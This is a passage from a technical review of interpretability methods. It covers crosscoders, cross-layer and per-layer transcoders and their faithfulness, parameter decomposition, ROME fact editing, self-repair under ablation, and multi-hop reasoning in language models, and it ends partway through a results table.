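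Latents in the 18-layer crosscoder experiment strengthened gradually, which could likewise come from joint building or from amplification. Lindsey and colleagues thought more research, ideally circuit analysis, was needed to tell which.

### Two measures of coherence

Long decoder vectors at many layers can make a crosscoder latent look like a feature of all those layers. Demou and colleagues asked whether the latent's activation also depends on all of them. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models and defined two scores. Norm coherence compares the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors:

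$$c^{\text{norm}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell \|d_{\ell,i}\|}{\max_\ell \|d_{\ell,i}\|}$$

Functional coherence uses the change in the latent's activation when one layer's vector is replaced with zeros in the crosscoder's input:

$$S_{\ell,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|z_i(x) - z_i(x \text{ without layer } \ell)|}{z_i(x)}\right], \qquad c^{\text{func}}_i = \frac{\sum_\ell S_{\ell,i}}{\max_\ell S_{\ell,i}}$$

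The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator of $S$ to avoid dividing by zero. Both scores run from 1, for a latent tied to one layer, to 8, for one tied equally to all eight. In Pythia 410M, standard crosscoders averaged above 7 on norm coherence but only about 2 on functional coherence. A typical latent therefore helps rebuild nearly all the layers while taking its information from about two.

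Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure of crosscoders and give two causes. Each layer has separate weights, so nothing links a latent's behaviour at one layer to its behaviour at another. The loss also does not reward a latent for depending on more than one layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder (factorized masked crosscoder), addresses both causes.

The factorization builds every encoder weight from three small matrices:

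$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j\,B_i\,C_\ell)$$

$A_j$ belongs to dimension $j$ of the residual stream, $B_i$ to latent $i$ and $C_\ell$ to layer $\ell$. The decoder has the same form. All 16,384 latents share the eight matrices $C_\ell$, and each latent uses the same $B_i$ at every layer. A training step that changes a latent at one layer therefore also changes it at the others. The total number of weights is about the same as in a standard crosscoder.

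Layer masking sets each layer's input to zero with 5% probability, independently for each token. With eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer masked. The fmxcoder must still reconstruct all eight layers, including the masked ones, so a latent that reads from only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked. Factorization alone left functional coherence at about 2, as did masking a standard crosscoder, but combining factorization and masking roughly doubled it.

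The table shows how useful the latents were. The probing scores are F1 scores, in percent, averaged over six text classification tasks, using the best single latent for each task. The last two columns count the latents whose strongest tokens shared a meaning, according to GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | SAE, probing | Crosscoder, probing | fmxcoder without masking, probing | fmxcoder with masking, probing | Crosscoder, semantic latents | fmxcoder with masking, semantic latents |
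| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 399 | 1,195 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 405 | 3,319 |

The fmxcoder is the better dictionary on these measures, and it also cut reconstruction error by 25 to 50% compared with a standard crosscoder. But the probing gain doesn't come from using more layers. The fmxcoder without masking had the best probing scores on all four models, but its functional coherence in Pythia 410M was no higher than a standard crosscoder's. For that model, raising the masking probability to 10% brought coherence to about 4 and lowered the probing score by as much as 14 points.

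The counts of semantic latents compare only the masked fmxcoder with the standard crosscoder, so we can't tell from them which of the two changes helped. Demou and colleagues also list individual latents from one fmxcoder, including one for US states and cities that scored 6.9 on functional coherence and one for digits that scored 1.0. This suggests a link between meaning and coherence, but the examples come from the two extremes of the range.

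### What the coherence scores reveal about the model

The functional coherence test masks only the dictionary's input, after the language model has run normally. The score therefore measures how the dictionary detects the feature, which can differ a great deal from how the model computes it.

If a persistent feature is equally readable at all eight layers, its functional coherence depends on how a latent reads it. In the same model, a latent that reads the feature at one layer has a coherence of 1, while a latent that averages all eight readings has a coherence of 8, because masking any layer removes an eighth of its activation. The score is just as ambiguous for a jointly built feature, because a latent can score 1 by reading the finished feature after the last contributing layer.

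One might therefore expect the low scores of standard crosscoders if the stream carries features forward, because when the same information is available in eight places, reading it in one or two is enough. High norm coherence is also consistent with this, since the decoder needs a long vector wherever the feature is present.

Masking also trains latents to be redundant. Demou and colleagues compare this to the redundant codes that protect a message from a noisy channel. A persistent feature is already present at several layers, so masking probably favours latents for persistent features. The higher coherence of the fmxcoder shows that many features can be read at several layers, but it is not evidence that several layers build them. Such evidence would require masking inside the language model, where later layers could respond to what was removed.

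### How much decoder weight goes forward

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) look more promising for this question because they predict what each MLP writes. If layer 5 writes a feature and later layers only carry it, the latent should need a decoder vector for layer 5 alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how much of a latent's decoder goes to later layers. For a latent that reads at layer $\ell$, with decoder vector $w_{\ell\to k}$ for layer $k$, their cross-layer decoder ratio is

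$$R = \frac{\sum_{k>\ell}\|w_{\ell\to k}\|^2}{\sum_{k\ge\ell}\|w_{\ell\to k}\|^2}$$

In two publicly available CLTs, one for Llama 3.2 1B and one for Gemma 2 2B, the ratio was generally above 0.8 for latents that didn't resemble any single MLP neuron. Late layers also had a separate group of neuron-like latents with a ratio of around 0.5.

Whether a ratio of 0.8 is high depends heavily on how many layers remain. If a latent that reads at the first of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers has equally long decoder vectors for all of them, its ratio is 25/26, or 0.96. If its vector for the first layer is twice as long as each of the others, the ratio is still 25/29, or 0.86. With only seven later layers, the same two patterns give 0.88 and 0.64. The ratio also depends on the size of the MLP outputs. In models where the stream grows with depth, later MLPs tend to write longer vectors, so a latent needs longer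 decoder vectors to explain the same share of their output.

Even after correcting for all this, a long decoder vector for layer 12 would show only that a latent read at layer 5 helps predict what layer 12 writes. Layer 12 may be doing its own part of a joint computation, or amplifying what it receives from layer 5. It may also write something that merely tends to occur with the feature.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the cross-layer connections are often unfaithful to the model. They base this partly on tests of per-layer transcoders, in which they compared how a transcoder's output and the real MLP's output respond to small changes in the input. In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron-like latents alone matched the MLP as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. In the CLTs, the latents that send the most weight forward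 are the least neuron-like, so they may be equally unfaithful.

They call this preliminary, and several layers building the feature jointly could also explain it. A feature built this way would use a combination of neurons in each of those layers, so its latent would resemble no single neuron and would send much of its weight forward, as observed.

### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition avoids some of these problems by splitting up the model's weights instead of its activations. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), writes all the weights as a sum of components, $\theta = \sum_c P_c$. The components are trained so that each is simple and only a few are needed for any one input. Each component can include weights from every matrix in the model. If layers 5 and 8 build a feature together, one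 component could contain the relevant weights from both layers.

APD has found such components in a small artificial network. The network had to compute $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ separately for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, 25 in each of two layers. The function takes one step, so the second layer doesn't need the first layer's output. Most of the components computed the function for a single input, using neurons in both layers, but more of them handled two inputs at once than in a one-layer version of the network.

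This is good evidence that training can produce jointly built features when a network has more layers than the computation has steps. It doesn't show how common such features are in language models, where the tasks are far more varied and the correct decomposition is unknown.

An APD component is as large as the whole model, which makes the method too expensive for most language models. Its successors use much smaller pieces, each the product of a column vector and a row vector inside one weight matrix:

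$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

A mechanism that spans several matrices then appears as several pieces, which someone has to group. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports mechanisms that span two and three layers in artificial networks like the one above. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the correct groups were known in advance in these tests, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* left a method for finding them to future work.

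*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied a stricter version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at every token. An adversary can scale each piece by any number from its $g$ to 1, and searches for the combination that changes the model's output most. Training minimizes both this change and the number of important pieces. Pieces marked as unimportant should therefore be removable in any combination.

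In the example, VPD should mark only layer 5's piece as important for a persistent feature. For a jointly built feature, it should mark the pieces in both layers, since layer 12 can't use the feature without both. Duplicates are harder because one copy has to stay, but VPD could mark the other as unimportant. Someone who relied on VPD to remove the fact would then overlook that other copy.

VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use and an average of 205 were active per token. Most pieces were easy to interpret individually, so Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped them. Their grouping method combines pieces that are often important on the same tokens. It can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different tokens, such as induction heads. It also can't distinguish joint building from amplification or multi-step computation, because in all three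 cases the pieces in both layers are important on the same tokens.

The importance values are not fully reliable either. After 20 steps of search, the adversary could change the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 (zero means no change). After 320 steps, the divergence reached 40.2, with the adversary making only changes that the importance values allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every possible attack, but they expect much better robustness to be achievable.

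*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) used a related method to decompose all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small together into 442,368 components. It traced a known circuit that works out which of two people a sentence refers to, and editing the weights of one attention head gave causal evidence for part of that circuit. The circuit spans several layers, but its parts do different jobs in sequence. The result shows that weight components can reveal multi-step computation in a real language model, but it doesn't show several layers building the same feature.

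### An experiment that would separate the cases

A direct test would change one layer's input and measure its output. To test layer 8, a researcher would subtract layer 5's contribution to the feature from layer 8's input but leave it in the stream for every other layer. In another run, the researcher would subtract layer 5's whole output from that input. The table gives the strength that layer 8 would write along $\phi$ in each case. In the amplified case, layer 5 writes 0.5 and layer 8 doubles it.

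| How the feature arises | Normal run | Layer 5's contribution to $\phi$ hidden | Layer 5's whole output hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carried forward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplified | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Built jointly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multi-step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Every row is different. Real models would give intermediate values, because a layer can both do some of its own computation and amplify what it receives. The results would show how much of the feature each layer contributes independently. Cutting the link between layers in this way can also test whether a CLT's shortcuts match the model.

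The feature's direction may change between layers, so the researcher would need a separate direction for each layer, which a crosscoder's decoder vectors could provide. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the layer rather than from removing the feature. Layer 5 can also influence layer 8 indirectly, through the layers between them or through attention to other tokens, and the researcher would have to block those routes too.

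The test would be most informative on a large random sample of features. Choosing features for their long decoder vectors at many layers would probably make both amplification and joint building look more common than they are.

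## Do cross-layer transcoders show the steps the model takes?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can match a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model produces them. Its latents can write to every later layer, so it can predict the result of a two-step computation directly from the first step's input and leave out the feature in between. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found this in a small network whose steps they had chosen. They call a circuit unfaithful if it reaches the right answer by different steps from the model's.

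### A network with two known steps

The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the answer is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The network has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

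The second layer has one neuron, which gives the answer:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so they don't interfere with each other.

Take $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$ and $d=1$. Then $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$ and $h = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are both $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 0$. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$, which means true. If $d$ changes to −1, $h$ falls to zero and the second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$. The second layer reads only the first layer's outputs, not the original inputs.

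Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced every output perfectly. In the PLTs, the second-layer latents read only $e$ to $h$ and were active only when the answer was true, like the real neuron.

The CLT used eight latents in the first layer and none in the second. Four of them responded to the input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the XOR results and the final answer. The other four each responded when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the matching outputs. The CLT had become a lookup table, with no indication that the answer depends on the two XORs.

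One step is enough because the answer can also be written directly in terms of the inputs:

$$\begin{aligned} i ={}& \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ &+ \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a+c-d-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

Each term is 1 for one of the four true combinations and 0 for the other 15 inputs. The second term, for example, is 1 for the input above. The formula also holds for every value between −1 and 1, so a CLT that had learned these four terms would still be right on inputs such as 0.5 that were not in its training data. Testing a CLT on new inputs is a good idea, but it could easily miss a shortcut like this one.

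The trained CLT's solution wasn't the sparsest available. Lange and colleagues set the penalty so that the CLT used about two latents per input. With one latent for each of the five real neurons, it would have used 1.25 per input on average, assuming that the decoders had bias terms for the constant part of each output. Either training didn't reach the best solution, or something besides the number of active latents favoured the shortcut.

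### What an extra decoder costs

Lange and colleagues point to the CLT penalty, which uses the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors. A latent that writes at strength 1 to $N$ layers therefore has a penalty of $\sqrt{N}$ (ignoring the tanh), while $N$ separate latents, one per layer, would have a total penalty of $N$. Extending an active latent from one layer to two adds 0.41 to the penalty, and extending it from nine layers to ten adds only 0.16, whereas a new latent in the later layer would add 1.

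A CLT needs some first-layer latents because only they can predict the first layer's output. Once those latents are active, using them to predict later layers as well adds little penalty, even when the model reaches the later results only through an intermediate feature. CLTs that fix the number of active latents have no penalty on decoder vectors. In the version by Zhuo and colleagues, long decoder vectors raise a latent's score, which makes the method more likely to keep it.

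The obvious fix is to add up the decoder lengths layer by layer, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers is $N$. Lange and colleagues thought this was the most promising fix to try first but had not yet trained a CLT that way. A researcher who tried it on Qwen 3 reported, in an online discussion of their work, seeing little difference in how the active latents were spread over the layers.

The tanh may explain this. The table gives the penalty for writes of strength 1, with both of the penalty's coefficients equal to 1.

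| What writes | Without tanh | With tanh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One latent, one layer | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| One latent, two layers, joined length | 1.41 | 0.89 |
| One latent, two layers, lengths added | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Two latents, one layer each | 2.00 | 1.52 |

Adding the lengths removes the lower penalty for cross-layer latents only if there is no tanh. With the tanh, one latent that writes to two layers is still penalized far less than two latents. Applying the tanh to each layer separately would raise the penalty to 1.52, but nobody seems to have tested this. The Qwen experiment is therefore only weak evidence against the decoder-penalty argument, though it shows that the simple fix may not work.

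Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. This should prevent the longest jumps. Training would also take much less memory, because a five-layer window in an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of about 3,200. But the two steps in the XOR network are in neighbouring layers, so any useful window would still allow a CLT to skip the second one.

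### Where the latents are in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs take such shortcuts in language models, their active latents should be concentrated in the early layers. To test this, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text and 10,000 latents per layer. They trained all the PLTs together and otherwise kept the two setups as similar as possible. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. The PLTs had similar numbers at every layer, so the unevenness comes from the CLT's design rather than from GPT-2's activations.

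However, a faithful CLT should be uneven too, because it replaces a chain of amplifying latents with a single latent at the start of the chain. We can't tell from the count whether a CLT has merged repeated copies of a feature or skipped a step. The effect also varies between CLTs. In the one that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3 8B, layer 16 of 36 had more active latents than the average layer.

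In a second comparison, Lange and colleagues used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B to add up the positive contributions to the model's top prediction, layer by layer from the first. Their paper gives the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another. With PLTs, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from latents in the first two layers.

This difference is striking, but part of it comes from how latents are counted. A CLT latent counts towards the layer where it reads, even if most of its effect comes from what it writes 20 layers later. The two dictionaries also came from different groups and weren't matched the way the GPT-2 ones were.

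Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible skipped step in their own work. In the PLT graph for the Zagreb and Copenhagen prompt, some Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforced each other. The CLT's graph shows none of this. They accept that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the model really works this way.

### Two accounts of the MIT licence

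The two tools can also lead to different conclusions about what a model has learned. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Lange and colleagues used both tools to find out why.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late-layer latents combine to produce the answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs by promoting more of them. The "sell" group gets its input from latents for software licences and the phrase "and/or", and some directly from words specific to the MIT licence. On this account, Gemma mostly applies general knowledge of grammar and context, and adds a small memorised correction.

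The CLT graph also has a latent that promotes "sell", and another that responds to the commas in this particular list. But their main inputs come directly from latents in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active almost all the time. The graph has no counterpart to the verb-list latents. If the graph is right, Gemma has simply memorised the licence.

Lange and colleagues checked whether the verb-list latents do anything outside the licence. The latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering with them at a factor of −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. So the latents also respond to text other than the licence, and they can control the form of the verb.

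This makes the PLT account more plausible but doesn't prove it. Steering a latent can work even if the model doesn't normally rely on it, and this may be true of the biology latent in Gemma 2B. Unlike the XOR network's circuit, Gemma's true circuit is unknown. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma may really use a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT would be right and the PLTs would show intermediate steps that the model doesn't take.

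### Per-layer transcoders can invent structure

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple case in which a PLT does invent something. The model to imitate is a single layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_j = |x_j| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

Each input is usually a random number between −1 and 1 or zero. A transcoder trained on such data learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical. The repeated example, $p$, had 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest. The transcoder now learned an extra latent just for $p$:

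$$\text{contribution to } y = p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

The real layer processes $p$ like any other input and has no such neuron. The transcoder also adjusted its ordinary latents for the first three inputs so that they stayed inactive on $p$. This makes the transcoder sparser, because $p$ now activates one latent instead of three. A CLT becomes sparser in the same way when one latent predicts the outputs of several layers, although in this example all three outputs belong to one layer.

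The transcoder can stop matching the real layer when the input changes slightly. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the extra latent correctly outputs 1 in all three places when $x = p$. If the first input drops to 0.9, the real layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1, but the transcoder outputs 0.9 three times because its one latent controls all three outputs.

Such latents appeared only when the data contained a repeated example and the training encouraged sparsity. The MIT licence appears in a huge number of software projects, so a transcoder might itself memorise the text. This could be why the CLT's account of the licence looks like pure memorisation. But Lange and colleagues also found that CLTs do badly on text the model has memorised, which is hard to explain if the CLTs had memorised it too.

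Results from larger models give more reason to doubt individual PLT latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting points. In the largest transcoders, only 22,000 of about a million latents had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those matched single MLP neurons. A latent that doesn't reappear may still respond to something meaningful, but it's hard to be sure the model has a corresponding part. It would be useful to know whether the verb-list latents, which are in layers 22 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B, reappear in a new run or match particular neurons.

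Some PLT latents do pass this kind of test. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a group of latents that matched neurons already known to take part in addition. Ablating these latents' contributions lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The usual scores don't help much in choosing between CLTs and PLTs. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors, from five research organisations, repeated and extended the work on attribution graphs. They report that CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs on GPT-2, though not dramatically better. But the CLT for the XOR network made no reconstruction errors, so it would get a perfect replacement score despite missing a step. Lindsey et al. also report that both kinds of transcoder can match a model's outputs without preserving the structure behind them. For example, there is evidence that models represent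 numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition contain lookup tables.

Olah suggests training transcoders to respond to small changes in the same way as the real layer. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. The training loss gets an extra term:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{TC}}\|_F^2$$

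This is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices. Calculating it in full would take too much computation, but comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to small random changes gives a good estimate. In the absolute-value example, the extra term mostly removed the invented latent. It should also penalise the XOR shortcut, because the real second layer responds to a change in $e$ when the answer is true, and a CLT with no second-layer latents can't.

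Matching the Jacobian may not work as well in large models. If a feature uses ten neurons that also help represent other features, the Jacobian will include small effects from all of those other features, so Olah wouldn't want a transcoder to match it perfectly.

### Cutting the link between two layers

Hiding one layer's output from another can also reveal a step that the transcoder skips. Lange and colleagues argue that researchers need this test, as well as ablations of single neurons, before concluding that several layers build a feature jointly.

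In the XOR network, hiding the first layer's output from the second makes the second layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$, so the answer changes from 1 to 0. In the CLT, the answer comes directly from first-layer latents, so it should still be 1. The test therefore shows that the CLT misrepresents how the network computes the answer, even though its reconstruction is perfect.

A network that spread one step over its layers would behave differently. Suppose a network computes AND for many pairs of inputs, using neurons assigned to layers at random, and writes the outputs in directions that no later layer reads. Hiding any layer's output from the other layers would then change nothing, and a CLT that represented the whole computation with latents in the first layer would be correct.

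The intervention tests that researchers usually run on CLT graphs can miss a skipped step. Ameisen and colleagues change a latent, calculate how its decoder vectors would alter the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and then hold those outputs fixed. They do this because adding the latent's writes at every layer could count its effect twice, if the write at layer 3 results from the one at layer 2. But holding the outputs fixed also prevents the layers in that range from responding to the change.

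This test would give a misleading result on the XOR network. Switching off the CLT latent for $a=1$, $b=-1$, $c=-1$, $d=1$ would remove $e$ and $h$ from the first layer's output and $i$ from the second's. The answer would disappear, as the CLT predicts, but only because the test itself removed it. Ameisen and colleagues note that direct arrows are nearly certain to pass this kind of test. The test really checks the knock-on effects further along the graph.

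Another test compared how the replacement model and the real 18-layer model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The match was much worse after more layers. PLTs had broadly similar results, so this test gives little reason to trust one tool over the other.

A CLT might show a shortcut, with an arrow running directly from a latent at layer 5 to an effect at layer 12. PLTs might suggest a feature in between, such as the list of verbs. To test the shortcut, a researcher could remove that feature from layer 12's input only and measure how much of the effect remains. If the effect barely changes, the shortcut is probably right. If most of it disappears, the CLT has skipped a step or merged a chain of amplifiers.

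Lange and colleagues suggest distinguishing these by direction. If the earlier layer's output is nearly at right angles to the later layer's, they regard the earlier output as a separate, intermediate feature. This works in the XOR network, where every value has its own direction. It's less reliable in language models, because a single feature's direction can change a lot between layers.

The test is also limited by the list of candidates, since a researcher can't hide a feature that neither tool has found. Even without candidates, a researcher can check whether a CLT has almost no active latents at a layer where the model's own neurons are clearly active. If so, the CLT has probably attributed that layer's computation to earlier layers.

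### Choosing what to remove

A skipped step can lead someone to edit the wrong layer. Suppose a developer wants the XOR network to stop computing the final AND but keep computing both XORs. In the CLT, the answer comes from four first-layer latents that also write the XOR results, so the developer would probably edit the first layer and damage the XORs. Removing the second layer's only neuron would have been enough, but the CLT has no latents in that layer from which the developer could see this.

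Editing the first layer would also leave that neuron intact. As soon as further training restored $e$ to $h$, the network could compute AND again without relearning it. The ability would then return quickly in a relearning test, and the CLT would not show why.

The licence is harder to remove because the right edit depends on whether the CLT or the PLTs describe the model correctly. If the CLT is right, the memorised text depends on latents in the first two layers, but many of those also identify ordinary words or are active on nearly all text, so removing them could do a lot of damage. If the PLTs are right, it is better to remove the small licence-specific contribution to "sell" than the verb-list latents, which Gemma seems to use for many other texts. Two-step factual questions pose the same problem when the intermediate fact has other uses.

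PLTs can cause the opposite mistake. If several layers build a feature in parallel, a PLT graph may show a chain of similar latents that looks like a sequence of steps. Someone reading the graph would expect removing the first latent to disable the rest, but the other layers could still write their share of the feature.

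## Do single-layer analyses and edits miss abilities that need several layers?

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, finds large effects in that region. But many individual facts trace to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at layer 6 should work best on the facts that trace to layer 6. Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly.

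They used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, trying nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{false}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

This score had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing effect at layer 6 (−0.13) and a correlation close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

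These two percentages are less striking than they look, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing problems and methods, where the choice of layer explained much less.

| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Goal of the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection | Normal | Raise the probability of a false answer |
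| Tracing reversal | Normal | Raise the probability of the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Lower the probability of the true answer |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Raise the probability of the true answer |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Raise the probability of the true answer |

They combined these with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Fact erasure is the most relevant case for unlearning, and even there, knowing where a fact traced to hardly helped. The partial exception was fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points. Some relationship is unsurprising there, because fact forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing. Fact forcing also has little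 practical use.

Editing more layers did not make the edits match the tracing any better. In these experiments, tracing restored five neighbouring layers at a time, and MEMIT and the wider fine-tuning could edit the same five. The match was also no better for facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts and a different localisation method, so the finding is unlikely to be specific to one set-up.

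Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, a 2026 study of ROME by He, Chen and colleagues, fits this explanation. In GPT-J, edits at layer 5 made the new answer more probable than the old one in every case, and edits at layer 20 did so in 94% of cases. The layer mattered more on paraphrases of the prompt used for the edit, where the rates were 99.5% for layer 5 and 73% for layer 20.

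### Self-repair

An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't hold the fact, and ablating a component that matters can have little effect. One reason ablation can have little effect is self-repair, in which later components offset part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

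*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the score of the next token without going through later layers. If nothing compensates, replacing the head's output should change the score by exactly the change in its direct effect, so the repair is the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\,\text{score} - \Delta\,\text{direct effect}$$

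Suppose ablating a head lowers its direct effect by 2.0 but lowers the score by only 0.5. Later components have made up the other 1.5, and a researcher who looked only at the score would think the head is a quarter as important as its direct effect suggests. This compensation is called self-repair. In Pythia 1B, it occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still had a small effect.

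Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the other components were already counteracting the ablated component, and that ablation removes what they were responding to rather than causing them to react to damage, as the term suggests. To test this, they had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

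They then varied the signal from those neurons. At a strength $\lambda$ of 1 the neurons had their normal values, at −1 they had the values from the partner statement, and at 0 they were halfway between. If a later component $r$ always responds in the same way, its contribution to the verdict should follow a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

For example, a later neuron with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ normally contributes −2, so it opposes the verdict. When the signal is removed ($\lambda = 0$), it contributes 1. An ablation would show this gain of 3 and suggest that the neuron had compensated as a backup, although its response to the signal never changed. Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative slope counterweights, and those with a positive slope, which pass the signal on, relays.

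Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after enough damage would have produced a bend. The weights alone also partly predicted the size of the slope, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In a known GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads tested followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

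This is good evidence for standing opposition in these tasks, but most of it comes from true-or-false verdicts read at a single token. The components were also chosen because their weights link them to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. The relationship is linear only between the normal signal and its full reversal.

Backups and counterweights both cause single ablations to understate a component's role. A backup may hold another copy of the fact, which would also have to be removed, but a counterweight may hold no copy.

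### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Some abilities need several layers because one step depends on the result of another. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Texas, which doesn't appear in the prompt, is called the bridge entity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced this example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Latents for Dallas led to latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to produce "Austin".

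In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for the two steps in six open models. They started with 82,020 two-step questions and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing. This filter would remove the Dallas example if the model also said "Austin" after "The capital of the state is" or "The capital of Dallas is".

To read what a vector contains, they used Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a second prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the vector represents. If the vector at "Dallas" made the model describe Texas, they counted the bridge as present. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable. They read the bridge at the last token of the starting entity ("Dallas") and the final answer at the last token of the prompt.

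| Model | Layers | Bridge, question answered correctly | Bridge, question answered wrongly | Final answer, question answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
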